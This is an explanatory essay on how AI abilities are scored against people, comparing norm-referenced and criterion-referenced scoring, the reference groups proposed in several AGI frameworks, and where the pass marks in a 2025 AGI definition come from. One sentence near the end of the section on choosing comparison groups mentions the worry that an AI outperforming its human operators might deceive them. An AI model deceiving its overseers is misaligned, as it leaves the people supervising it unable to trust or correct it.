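# Scoring AI abilities against a well-educated adult or against population norms

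## How AI abilities are scored against people

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with the full breadth of a person's mental abilities. Researchers have proposed many ways to tell whether a system qualifies, including one based on the psychological testing of people. They list human mental abilities, such as reasoning, memory and vision, test the system on each, and compare its results with what people can do. This method needs a threshold for how well the system must do. The threshold can be the performance of a kind of person (such as a well-educated adult), a position in the range of human results (such as better than half of all adults) or a fixed score (such as nine in ten answers correct). The same system may reach human level under one threshold but not another.

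People often claim that AI has reached AGI without stating the rule they are judging it by. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) reports that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Ben Goertzel, one of the pioneers of the field, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". It may be, but humans were the only working example of general intelligence available to the people who wrote these definitions.

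### Why 86% means nothing by itself

If an AI system answers 86% of the questions on an addition test correctly, we can't tell whether that is good without more information, because the percentage depends on the questions chosen as well as the system's ability. *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976), a monograph on how test makers set standards, gives an example from New Jersey, where seventh-grade pupils averaged 86% on addition problems set out vertically and 46% on those set out horizontally. A score of 86% would therefore be average on the vertical problems but far above average on the horizontal ones. Glass found the same effect in a reading test for second-graders. Asked to mark the word they heard, 88% of pupils picked out "girl" and only 56% picked out "firm", though both questions test the same narrow skill.

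A test score can be interpreted by what someone with that score can do or by how other people score. Graziotin, Lenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering*, imagine a programmer who scores 38 on a debugging test. She can begin to interpret her score if she learns that 38 means being able to open the debugger and nothing more, or if she learns that developers average 42, or 400.

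### Glaser's distinction

The names for these two readings go back to Robert Glaser, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh. In ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), the educational testing specialist James Popham recounts that Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews during the Second World War and compared each trainee's score with those of earlier trainees. That suited the armed forces, which had limited places and wanted the best applicants. In the late 1950s Glaser took up programmed instruction, in which pupils work through small steps and the writers keep revising the material until nearly everyone learns it. Almost all the scores were now near the top, so ranking pupils against one another made no sense. In 1963 Glaser therefore distinguished a second kind of measure, one that depends on "an absolute standard of quality" (quoted in Livingston, *Comments on criterion-referenced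 testing*, 1980).

A norm-referenced score shows where a result falls among the results of other people, called the reference group. The people from that group who actually take the test are the norming sample. The most familiar norm-referenced score is the percentile, the percentage of the reference group that a result beats. A criterion-referenced score shows whether a result meets a fixed standard of performance, however many people meet it. The pass mark, which test specialists call a cut score, is the result needed to earn credit for an ability. Full marks are the most credit an ability can earn, even if performance improves further.

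A score relative to other people and a score for content mastered are easy to confuse because both are often given as percentages. In *Popham on the Types of Test*, on New Learning Online, Popham contrasts a student who did better than 85% of the norm group with a student who mastered 85% of the content. Neither figure determines the other. A pupil who spells 90% of the words on a list correctly may be at the 30th percentile, the 78th or the 98th, depending on how well the comparison group spells.

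Popham also insists that "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" describe how a score is interpreted, not the test itself. A school district can write a mathematics test to find out which skills its pupils have mastered, collect results for some years, and then, without changing the questions, publish tables that rank each new pupil against the earlier ones. Scores on an AI benchmark can also be interpreted either way, provided that people have taken it.

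People have disagreed about what "criterion" means ever since. Livingston found two ideas in Glaser's article: an absolute standard, and a description of the behaviour that marks each level of proficiency. Glass held that Glaser mainly meant the description. He traced the pass mark to Robert Mager, whose 1962 handbook told teachers to attach a minimum acceptable performance to every objective, and said Popham then conflated the two. In a 2014 article, Popham partly conceded this, writing that he and a co-author "failed to take a clear stance", and favoured the description. For AI too, a list of what a system can and cannot do is informative without a pass mark, but awarding credit for an ability also requires a minimum level of performance.

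### One result, three readings

In this invented example, 1,000 adults, 300 of them university graduates, sit the same test as the system that scored 86%. To keep the counting simple, none of them scores exactly 86%.

| Reference group | People tested | People below 86% | The system's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 300 | 120 | 40th |
| All other adults | 700 | 580 | 83rd |
| All adults | 1,000 | 700 | 70th |

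The system's answers place it below the median for graduates but well above the median for all adults. An evaluator who has set the pass mark at 90% fails it on those same answers, whichever group she has in mind.

The two kinds of score also respond differently to change. If schools improve and the next thousand adults do better, the system's percentile falls even though its answers are the same, but it still fails the 90% threshold. If the evaluator swaps some hard questions for easy ones, the system may pass that threshold without having learned anything. Its percentile should hardly change, since people find the new questions easier too. Evaluators can't assume this with AI, though, because some tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines.

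Where results spread out in roughly the bell shape of a normal distribution, Graziotin and colleagues recommend another norm-referenced score, the Z score. It is the result minus the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely results scatter around that mean:

Z = (result − mean) / standard deviation

If the adults in the example average 78% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the system's Z score is (86 − 78) / 15, or about 0.53. On a normal curve, that corresponds to the 70th percentile, in line with the count. But the same curve puts about 7% of adults above 100%, an impossible score, so counting people is safer on a test with many high scores.

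### Two frameworks for AI

Evaluators need a list of abilities to score, and they usually take it from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory. The theory sorts human mental abilities into broad abilities, each made up of narrow ones such as induction, associative memory or spatial scanning. It grew out of a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and most major intelligence tests for individuals now follow its structure. Evaluators must decide separately how well an AI system has to do on each ability.

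*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) builds on CHC theory and defines AGI as an AI system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the breadth and depth of its mental abilities. It measures this with an AGI Score from 0% to 100%. Ten broad abilities are worth 10% each, and each is divided into narrower ones worth a few points. Arithmetic, for instance, is worth 2%. A grader awards the points by judging whether the system can do a set of described tasks, only some of which have definite pass marks. The tasks are not a fixed dataset, and the paper acknowledges that different graders may reach different totals.

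Its two worked cases are OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
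| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| AGI Score | 27% | 57% |

Newer models have replaced both systems, but in August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two. The table shows how the cap works. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so no later advance in mathematics could have raised its total. The total could rise only through gains in its weaker abilities, above all long-term memory storage, where it scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues offer the total as a convenience and warn that it can mislead, since a system could reach 90% and still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next. They advise evaluators to publish the cognitive profile too, which shows the result for each ability.

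In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that earlier efforts, including the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, "lack robust comparisons to human performance". They propose giving the same tasks to the AI system and to a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculating the percentage of those people the system beats on each of ten abilities. They drop the total score and report the ten results separately, so a strong result in one ability cannot hide a weak result in another.

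Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties, drawn from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and steering one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. The list omits speed, which accounts for up to 10% of the AGI Score. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

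The DeepMind paper profiles three hypothetical systems and no real ones, so it has no results to compare with the AGI Scores of 27% and 57%. Even results from real systems would not be comparable, because an AGI Score of 57% means that a system earned 57 of 100 possible points, not that it outperformed 57% of people at anything.

### Fixed standards that come from people

The 2025 definition roughly fits criterion-referenced scoring, and the 2026 framework roughly fits norm-referenced scoring. The two kinds mix in practice because fixed standards are often based on what people achieve.

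Glass collected examples of what he called "pure norm-referencing", in which a fixed pass mark is taken from other pupils' scores. California introduced an examination to certify pupils over 16 who wanted to leave high school early, and set the pass mark at the median score of graduating seniors. Arizona required pupils about to graduate to reach a reading level of "9.0 grade-equivalent units", which is the median score of ninth-graders in September, although it sounds like a description of how well somebody reads.

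Other standards come from what Glass mockingly called "counting backwards from 100%". The test maker starts from the view that everyone should get everything right, then subtracts some points for slips. Ralph Tyler, an authority on school assessment, subtracted 15 points and put mastery at 85%. The system with 86% passes under Tyler's rule but fails under one that subtracts 10 points, and Glass saw no reason beyond taste to prefer either allowance. *Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025), a teaching text for test specialists, calls the old either/or outdated.

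Both AI frameworks combine scoring against set tasks with comparison to a group of people. Hendrycks and colleagues grade a system on tasks, but they chose those tasks with a group of people in mind. For example, they count a fact as general knowledge if most well-educated people know it or have at least encountered it. However, they explain that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered everything on the list, not someone with a college degree. Burnell and colleagues start from the distribution of human performance, but they also describe a system above the human median on all ten faculties as likely to perform well in many real-world settings. A reader who takes this as the threshold for AGI is using a percentile as a pass mark.

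### The evaluator's choices, in order

Scoring an AI system against people requires a series of decisions, and the early ones limit the later ones.

1. Which people form the reference group. In the invented example, moving from graduates to all adults lifted the same answers by 30 percentiles.
2. Where the pass marks come from, if there are any: from what the group typically achieves, or from a judgement about what mastery requires.
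3. How to collect the human results. A percentile needs a norming sample that resembles the reference group and does the same tasks under the same conditions. A fixed standard can do without one, at the price that nobody knows how many people would pass.
4. How far up the scale should reach. A sample of a thousand adults contains few experts or none, so an evaluator interested in rare ability may prefer to define difficulty by the share of all living people who would succeed.
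5. What to do when the system outperforms everyone in the sample: stop at full marks, or find some way to keep counting.
6. How to allow for education, language and culture. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral, so a capable adult from elsewhere might lose points on them.
7. What to publish. A single total is easy to quote and a profile is harder to misread, but neither tells a reader much unless the evaluator also names the people or the standard behind it.

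## Choosing which people to compare with

Researchers have proposed comparing AI systems with at least six groups of people, ranging from everyone alive to a few experts in one field. Others include the median person, the well-educated adult, adults who finished secondary school, and adults who have learned the skill being tested. There is a reasonable case for each, and much of the confusion comes from researchers who name one group and then use another.

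### The median person

The median person is the simplest choice. A system above the median does better than most people, which is roughly what "human level" means in ordinary speech, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide who counts as educated or skilled.

Comparing an AI with a typical person works badly for tasks that most people never learn. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes a definition common in surveys of AI experts, under which a machine reaches a high level of intelligence when it can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". But a typical human can't carry out most professions. She couldn't land an airliner or take out an appendix, for example, so a system that failed at these tasks slightly less badly would satisfy the wording. Survey respondents presumably pictured a typical pilot and a typical surgeon,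 which means using a different reference group for each profession.

*Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) makes a similar mistake. It sets out to test whether chatbots perform like an average American, but its benchmark for tasks that need advanced knowledge is the 37% of US adults with at least a bachelor's degree, which the average American doesn't have.

### The well-educated adult

Much of what people expect from a general intelligence, such as algebra or clear writing, is learned in school. That is the best argument for comparing AI with a well-educated adult, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. Their choice also limits how high the standard can be. They explicitly exclude a "superhuman aggregate" of everything that well-educated people collectively know and can do, so a system need not be a chemist, a lawyer and a historian at once.

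However, the several descriptions of this adult fit different people. The one-sentence definition requires a system to match "a well-educated adult", which most readers will take to mean a typical one. Real graduates have uneven abilities. One writes well but has forgotten all her calculus, and another can't sing in tune.

When it explains the scope of its definition, "A Definition of AGI" refers to abilities "frequently possessed by well-educated individuals" rather than to a single adult. There may be no one who has every ability on a list of common ones. If ten graduates are tested on ten abilities and each fails a different one, nine of them have any given ability, but none has all ten. A person who did have all ten would be more able than any of these graduates, though far less able than all graduates combined.

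The "highly proficient" person represented by a score of 100% is different again. Judging by the sample questions, she can name the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, describe the role of Iran's Guardian Council, discuss the pose called contrapposto in ancient sculpture, find the value of *k* for which the integral of *kxe*^(−2*x*) from zero to infinity equals 1, and pick out the wrong note in a piece of music. Many graduates could do one or two of these things, but very few could do them all.

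The difference matters because Hendrycks and colleagues also say that 100% signifies AGI. A system exactly as able as a typical graduate would satisfy their one-sentence definition but score below 100%. We don't know how far below, because they report AGI Scores for two AI systems and no humans.

Even the definition of general knowledge varies slightly. In one place, a fact counts if it is important enough that most well-educated people have encountered it, and in another, if most adults have.

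Aguilera Briones (2026) takes a more favourable view in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. The paper sorts definitions of AGI into families and rates each family high, partial or low on five criteria, including how precisely the definition states whom or what a system must match. Aguilera Briones rates the 2025 definition high on this criterion because the well-educated adult is "specified against population norms".

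Its text doesn't support this. Hendrycks and colleagues name no country, age range or level of schooling for their adult, and they set aside the most obvious test of being well educated, a college degree. An AGI Score also doesn't show where a system would rank among people. The rules in Aguilera Briones's own appendix give a definition only a partial mark if it names a group whose "occupational, demographic, cost, quality or task boundary requires further specification". That seems to describe this case exactly. Still, "well-educated adult" is much more precise than "human", and Aguilera Briones's paper acknowledges that one person did all the marking and invites others to contest it.

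A separate argument in the same paper holds up better. Aguilera Briones considers the claim that AI systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim can succeed if outperforming the adult on a broad enough set of tasks is sufficient. But Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to equal the adult across the whole range of abilities, and by that standard the claim failed on the evidence of 2024 and 2025, because systems then had almost no long-term memory storage. Two people can both compare AI with a well-educated adult and reach opposite verdicts, so the standard must also specify how many of the adult's abilities a system has to match.

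### Adults who finished secondary school

Burnell and colleagues consider it critical to sample people widely, because they want to see the full range of human ability. But they also want to know how AI systems will cope with real situations, which call for knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only as adults and sharpen through formal education. Their compromise is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which they equate with a high-school degree in the United States.

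This group is more practical to use than the well-educated adult because an evaluator can check who belongs to it. It also stays the same for all ten faculties. If a system is at the 60th percentile in memory and the 40th in reasoning, both figures refer to the same people, so they can be meaningfully compared.

How much the education requirement raises the standard depends on the country. Suppose, as the extreme case, that everyone without the required schooling scores below everyone who has it. The median of the remaining adults then sits as high among all adults as it possibly can:

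highest possible percentile of the new median = (100 + percentage left out) / 2

According to US Census figures in *Have We Reached AGI?*, 9% of adults aged 25 and over had no high-school diploma in 2022. Excluding them could raise the median to the 54.5th percentile of all adults at most, which is a minor change. Requiring a bachelor's degree would exclude 63% and could raise the median as far as the 81.5th percentile. In a country where half of all adults didn't finish high school, the high-school requirement alone could raise it to the 75th. Burnell and colleagues don't name a country for their sample, so the same rule could produce quite different standards depending on the country.

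The requirement also leaves out capable people who never had the chance to finish school. An adult sample leaves out children, which may matter most for learning, one of the ten faculties. The psychologist Alison Gopnik says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that young children are flexible and fast learners, though poor long-term planners. Adults may therefore be easier to beat than children at some kinds of learning.

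Rare experts will mostly be missing from the sample too. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample captures the full scope of human ability. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

### People who have the skill

An earlier Google DeepMind framework, which shares three authors with the 2026 one, used a different group. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI", compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. The levels are as follows, with the authors' examples of systems that reach each one in a narrow field:

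| Level | Performance required | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1971 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Apple's voice assistant |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a grammar checker |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, a chess computer |
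| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging overall.

Language ability illustrates why it can be better to compare with skilled people. A typical ten-year-old in Finland writes better Finnish than 99% of the people alive, because hardly anyone else writes Finnish. Her percentile among all adults would therefore suggest exceptional talent, while a comparison with people fluent in Finnish would show that she is still learning to write.

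This group is also fairly well specified, more so than the well-educated adult, although Aguilera Briones rates it as only partial. But someone has to decide how much skill a person needs to belong to the group. That is manageable for English and much harder for drawing, which nearly everyone can do a little. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. Their own rule requires it to beat 90% of adults who have the skill. If those adults are illustrators, drawing better than most people doesn't show that DALL-E 2 meets the rule.

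Percentiles also stop being comparable across tasks. Reaching the 50th percentile among people who can prove theorems is a rare accomplishment, while reaching it among people who can write English takes only ordinary literacy. As Scientific American noted, the framework came without a method for establishing the human benchmarks, so evaluators would have to decide how to set them for each task.

Evaluators can also compare AI systems with experts, a more selective group than well-educated adults. Once AI systems outperform nearly all ordinary adults at a task, only a comparison with experts can show whether the next system is better. In specialised work, experts are also the people who would otherwise do the job.

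Researchers who compare AI systems with experts choose those experts with some care. For *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, the researchers recruited 24 people with direct experience of the relevant kind of research. Some had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

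A baseline of this kind depends on how many people try. If *n* experts attempt a task, the best of them will land, on average, at this percentile among experts of the same kind:

average percentile of the best attempt = 100 × *n* / (*n* + 1)

The best of two expert attempts falls, on average, at the 67th percentile of expert attempts, and the best of five falls at the 83rd. An evaluator who can afford more experts therefore sets a higher standard, even if the experts are no better.

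*SciPredict* (2026) tests whether AI can predict the outcomes of scientific experiments. In its baseline group, 74.4% of the members hold doctorates. The researchers matched each person's expertise to the tasks, since a doctorate in biology doesn't make anyone an expert in physics. This is sensible, but it means that a system that equals the experts on the whole test has equalled a team of specialists, each working in their own field. No single scientist could have produced that score. Taking the best attempt on each task, as in *TasteVal*, has the same effect. Expert baselines therefore reintroduce, on a small scale, the combination of many people's abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues were careful to exclude.

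### Everyone alive

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that AI researchers often compare models with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or paid online workers. People from rich Western countries are also heavily overrepresented in these samples. This makes "human level" on one benchmark hard to compare with "human level" on another. The paper proposes using the whole world population as the reference for every benchmark.

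A major advantage of comparing AI with all of humanity is that the evaluator doesn't have to justify leaving anyone out. The comparison can also answer questions that no convenience sample can. Romero and colleagues, for example, ask what level of logical reasoning 30% of humans can reach, and whether an AI system reaches it. Because nobody can test a random sample of humanity on every benchmark, Romero and colleagues have to estimate the results with the help of language models.

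"Better than most people alive" sounds more impressive than it is, because everyone alive is in some ways an undemanding comparison group. It includes infants, people with advanced dementia and, for any given task, many people who never had the chance to learn it. Most people alive can't read English, so reading it better than most of humanity is a very small achievement. India and China together have more than a third of the world's people, so what their schools teach strongly affects the median. The comparison is still appropriate if the question is about humanity as a whole.

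### Objections to any human yardstick

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that choosing whom to compare AI with is never purely technical. Calling behaviour intelligent partly describes it and partly expresses approval, so anyone who defines human-level AI has already judged which abilities are worth having. They note that the usual emphasis on being good at everything overlooks how much people differ, since not everyone is a polymath. Comparing a system with one individual is a choice too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has also used the combined intellectual capability of all humanity as a yardstick, and researchers who aimed for that might build very different systems.

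Choosing a comparison group involves values. A rule that counts only people who finished school, for example, treats their abilities as the normal ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think people can legitimately disagree about such values, and they ask for the choices to be made openly. They don't claim that all groups are equally good, nor does that follow from their view. They also observe that the best standard for assessing risk need not be the best one for measuring progress, which is a reason to choose the group to suit the purpose.

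*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a broader objection, that "human-level intelligence" is only "a sociological comparison" and can't define AGI. Humans differ so much in culture, schooling and access to tools that the phrase has no clear reference point. Even a representative human isn't general in any formal sense, because people are adapted to a narrow range of tasks and routinely fail at others that are trivial for a machine, such as large-scale arithmetic.

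I think the first half of this is right about the bare word "human" but much weaker when someone has specified a group of people. The second half is a good reason to keep people out of a mathematical theory of intelligence, but many of the questions people ask about AGI, such as what will happen to their jobs, are sociological. Romero and colleagues offer a useful analogy with taking the average human foot as a unit of length and using it to measure things that aren't feet. A unit has to be stable and widely understood, but it doesn't have to be the essence of what it measures.

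Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, tries to define intelligence without using humans as the standard. He calls human-level definitions intuitive but "anthropocentric and hard to quantify", and instead defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with limited resources. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, plus additional ones.

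The rule doesn't rank most pairs of systems. If one is better at proofs and the other at remembering last week's conversation, neither can do everything the other can. The rule also doesn't set how much adaptability is enough for AGI. When Bennett needs a threshold, he uses an "artificial scientist" that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist and can plan and carry out useful experiments. This threshold again depends on a comparison with humans, and it leaves open which scientist to compare with.

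### Matching the group to the question

To judge whether AI can replace a worker, evaluators should compare it with the people who now do that job. A system that matches the median working bookkeeper is already better than half of them, but one that only matches the median adult at bookkeeping is no threat to bookkeepers, because most adults have never done the work. Morris and colleagues think that OpenAI's definition of AGI, under which AI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, best fits their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile. But they expect job losses to begin at the Expert level, and employers who care about price may replace workers even sooner. The people in the comparison should also have their normal tools. Morris and colleagues argue, for example, that evaluators should compare self-driving cars with drivers who have modern safety aids. Hendrycks and colleagues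 say that their AGI Score is the wrong measure for judging replacement, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

A person is a single mind with many abilities, so an evaluator asking whether AI can match a person has to use the same reference group for every ability. This rules out groups that change with the task, including teams of experts. Adults who finished secondary school are a reasonable choice if the evaluator names the country. "Well-educated adult" could also work if evaluators agreed on one of its meanings and tested adults who fit it.

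For tracking progress over many years, keeping the comparison group the same matters more than which group is chosen. Human performance changes with schooling and culture. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that schoolchildren who learn calculus or basic programming do things that were out of reach for people a few hundred years ago. Evaluators should therefore fix the group at a particular date. The group should also cover a wide range of ability, or the best systems will soon outperform everyone in it. Everyone alive on that date would cover such a range, at least in principle, though evaluators would still need to find enough experts to measure the top of it.

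Safety questions may require comparing an AI with the people who supervise it, a group that none of these proposals singles out. Morris and colleagues worry about an AI that outperforms its human operators on a broad range of tasks and might deceive them. Whether it could succeed depends on the abilities of those particular operators and the tools they have, not on the abilities of the median adult.

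## Where the pass marks in the 2025 definition come from

To score an AI system against a well-educated adult, an evaluator also has to decide how well such an adult would do on each test. Hendrycks and colleagues do this in ten appendices, one for each broad ability. They take some pass marks from exams and others from experiments in which a few people did the same test as an AI system. For more than a third of the points, they give no number, only examples of what the system should be able to do.

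| Where the pass mark comes from | Examples | Points available | Points GPT-5 earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A percentile of human results | Pattern puzzles: half credit from the 50th percentile, full credit from the 90th | 4 | 2 |
| A published "human-level" result | 86% on logic questions; 87.5% and 85.4% on two tests of social understanding; error rates below 5.83% and 12.69% in transcribing speech | 8 | 8 |
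| An exam grade | A 5 on Advanced Placement exams; 4 out of 6 for GRE essays | 9 | 9 |
| A level without a stated source | 95% on arithmetic word problems; 85% on everyday physics; fewer than 15 errors in sorting cards | 27 | 15–17 |
| The average or typical well-educated adult | Reaction time; listing uses of a pencil in a minute | 16 | 7 |
| No number, only example tasks | Calculus; recalling a story two days later; a natural-sounding voice | 36 | 14–16 |

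Hendrycks and colleagues publish the marks and weights but don't sort them this way, and doing so takes some judgement. For example, visual perception counts here as having a numerical level, though only two of its five tasks have one. Two of GPT-5's working-memory points could go in either of two rows because the paper doesn't identify the tasks they were awarded for.

GPT-5 earned every point that depended on an exam or a published human result. Of the 43 points it missed, 20 to 22 have no numerical pass mark, and another 9 depend on a comparison with the average adult. Most of the points it missed are therefore those that the definition specifies least exactly.

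### The one test scored by percentile

Induction means working out a rule from examples. To test it, Hendrycks and colleagues use Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which a person has to fill in the missing pattern in a grid. Their two sets of puzzles are private, which makes it harder for AI companies to train on them but means that outside graders need their own sets. Each set exists in pictures and in words, and each format is worth up to 2 points. For each format, they average the AI system's percentiles on the two sets and give no points below the 50th percentile, 1 point from the 50th, and 2 from the 90th.

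A system that improves from the 50th percentile to the 89th gains nothing, but reaching the 90th doubles its points. The percentiles are relative to "a human population" that the paper doesn't describe. If that population is all adults, the 90th percentile is probably easier to reach than if it is only graduates.

Aguilera Briones describes a definition based on population norms, but that description strictly fits only these 4 points out of 100. It could fit another 16 if somebody measured the average adult's speed and fluency.

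### Who the humans were

The five pass marks labelled "human-level" come from four groups of people, none of which was large or chosen to represent well-educated adults.

The pass mark for deduction, 86%, is the average score of three postgraduate students on 500 questions from *LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020). The full dataset has 8,678 multiple-choice logic questions from China's national civil service examination. One question describes who knows whom in a group of friends and asks which person must be from Shanghai and have a master's degree. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the 86% figure to LogiQA 2.0, a revised version from 2023.

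Liu and colleagues also report a ceiling of 95%, the share of questions that at least one of the three students got right. If each student had missed 14% of the questions independently, all three would have missed the same question only about 0.3% of the time (0.14³), and the ceiling would have been 99.7%. In fact, all three missed the same 5%. Those questions either were much harder than the rest or had official answers that a careful reader could dispute. If many of those answers are disputable, a system could reason well and still lose marks.

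Theory of mind, the ability to understand that other people may know or believe different things, has two pass marks, and a system must reach both. The first test, *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023), uses conversations that characters leave and rejoin, and the reader has to keep track of what each of them missed. It includes several types of question about the same piece of information, and a set counts as solved only if every answer is right. Volunteers, all graduate students in computer science, worked through 32 sets and solved 28, which gives the pass mark of 87.5%. If they had solved one set fewer, the pass mark would have been 84.4%, and with one more it would have been 90.6%. If the 32 sets are treated as a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the students' true success rate runs from about 72% to 95%.

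The students also had less to get right than the AI systems. Both answered three types of question in each set, but the AI systems had to answer yes-or-no questions as well. Kim and colleagues left these out for the students because they considered them redundant for people.

Hendrycks and colleagues ask for "an accuracy level" of 87.5% but do not mention whole sets, so whether a model passes can depend on how the grader measures accuracy. In June 2023, GPT-4 scored 90.3 out of 100 on the yes-or-no questions about who had a piece of information, but it solved only 26.6% of whole sets, even when told to reason step by step. A grader who counted only the yes-or-no questions would have passed it.

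The other test has 2,860 multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, such as why somebody who has just won a piano competition might feel guilty. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ToMBench*, paid 20 graduate students $15 each to complete the Chinese version "together", which probably means that they divided up the questions and each answered about 143. They averaged 85.4% across eight types of task, or 86.1% when the researchers grouped the same material by ability. Hendrycks and colleagues use the lower figure.

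The researchers wrote the questions and the answer key themselves, and after discussing the doubtful cases they agreed on 99.4% of the answers. The students had no such discussion, so some of the 14.6% of their answers marked wrong may come from interpreting a story reasonably but differently from the researchers.

Speech recognition is worth 4 points, half for clean recordings and half for noisy ones. Both marks are word error rates on LibriSpeech, a collection of people reading books aloud:

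word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct text

The system's word error rate has to be below 5.83% on the clean recordings, about one error in 17 words, and below 12.69% on a harder set, about one in eight. Both figures come from *Deep Speech 2* (2015), a paper on a speech recognition system built by the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to transcribe clips of about five seconds. The workers could replay a clip as often as they liked and spent an average of 27 seconds on each. Two workers transcribed each clip, and the researchers kept the better version.

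Keeping the better of two versions raises the human standard, as it does with expert baselines. No worker could have produced that score alone, because choosing the better version requires the correct text. On the other hand, people doing a quick online job probably transcribe less accurately than people can. Baidu's own system had an error rate of 5.33% on the clean recordings, so AI had passed that mark a decade before Hendrycks and colleagues adopted it.

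Researchers who measure human transcribers more carefully can get quite different results. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) recounts Microsoft's claim, the first of its kind, that AI had matched people at transcribing conversations. Microsoft's human transcribers had error rates of 5.9% on one set of telephone calls and 11.3% on another, and its AI system did very slightly better. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) describes an attempt to verify the claim. The researchers' own system had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, both lower than Microsoft's human figures. They still concluded that it fell short of human performance, because they had measured people again and found considerably lower error rates than Microsoft had.

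Even if all five figures are accurate, they represent different levels of ability. For deduction, a system has to match the average of three postgraduates, and for speech it has to beat the better of two online workers. When a pass mark is a group's average, roughly half the group would fail it.

### Exam grades

Exams determine 9 points: 6 for science, social science and history, and 3 for writing.

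Advanced Placement (AP) exams come at the end of college-level courses that pupils take in high school, mostly in the United States. The candidates are mainly teenagers who chose a demanding course and spent months preparing. The College Board, which runs the exams, grades them from 1 to 5 and intends a 5 to match a fixed standard, an A in the equivalent college course. Hendrycks and colleagues instead say that a 5 often puts a candidate at about the 80th percentile or better among those who sat the exam.

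These two ways of reading a 5 can diverge. In the early 2020s the College Board reset its grade boundaries in several subjects, and the share of high grades rose in some of them. If the share of candidates with a 5 rises from 15% to 20%, the lowest result that earns a 5 drops from the 85th percentile to the 80th, even though the grade is still a 5. A grader who uses AP exams should therefore state the exam year.

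For a well-educated adult, a 5 is a high standard. Many graduates never took chemistry beyond school, and most of those who did would need to revise before sitting the exam again. But Hendrycks and colleagues soften this standard by requiring a 5 in only some subjects. In science, a 5 in any two of physics, chemistry and biology earns full marks (physics requires a 5 on two separate exams), so a system that knew no biology could still get full marks. Social science has five subjects and history has four, and each also requires two for full marks. Hendrycks and colleagues justify this by saying that they test for "appreciable knowledge" of an area, not knowledge of every subject in it.

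The rule makes some areas easier than others. Suppose that a candidate has the same chance *p* of getting a 5 in each of *n* subjects, independently. Her chance of getting at least two is:

chance of full marks = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

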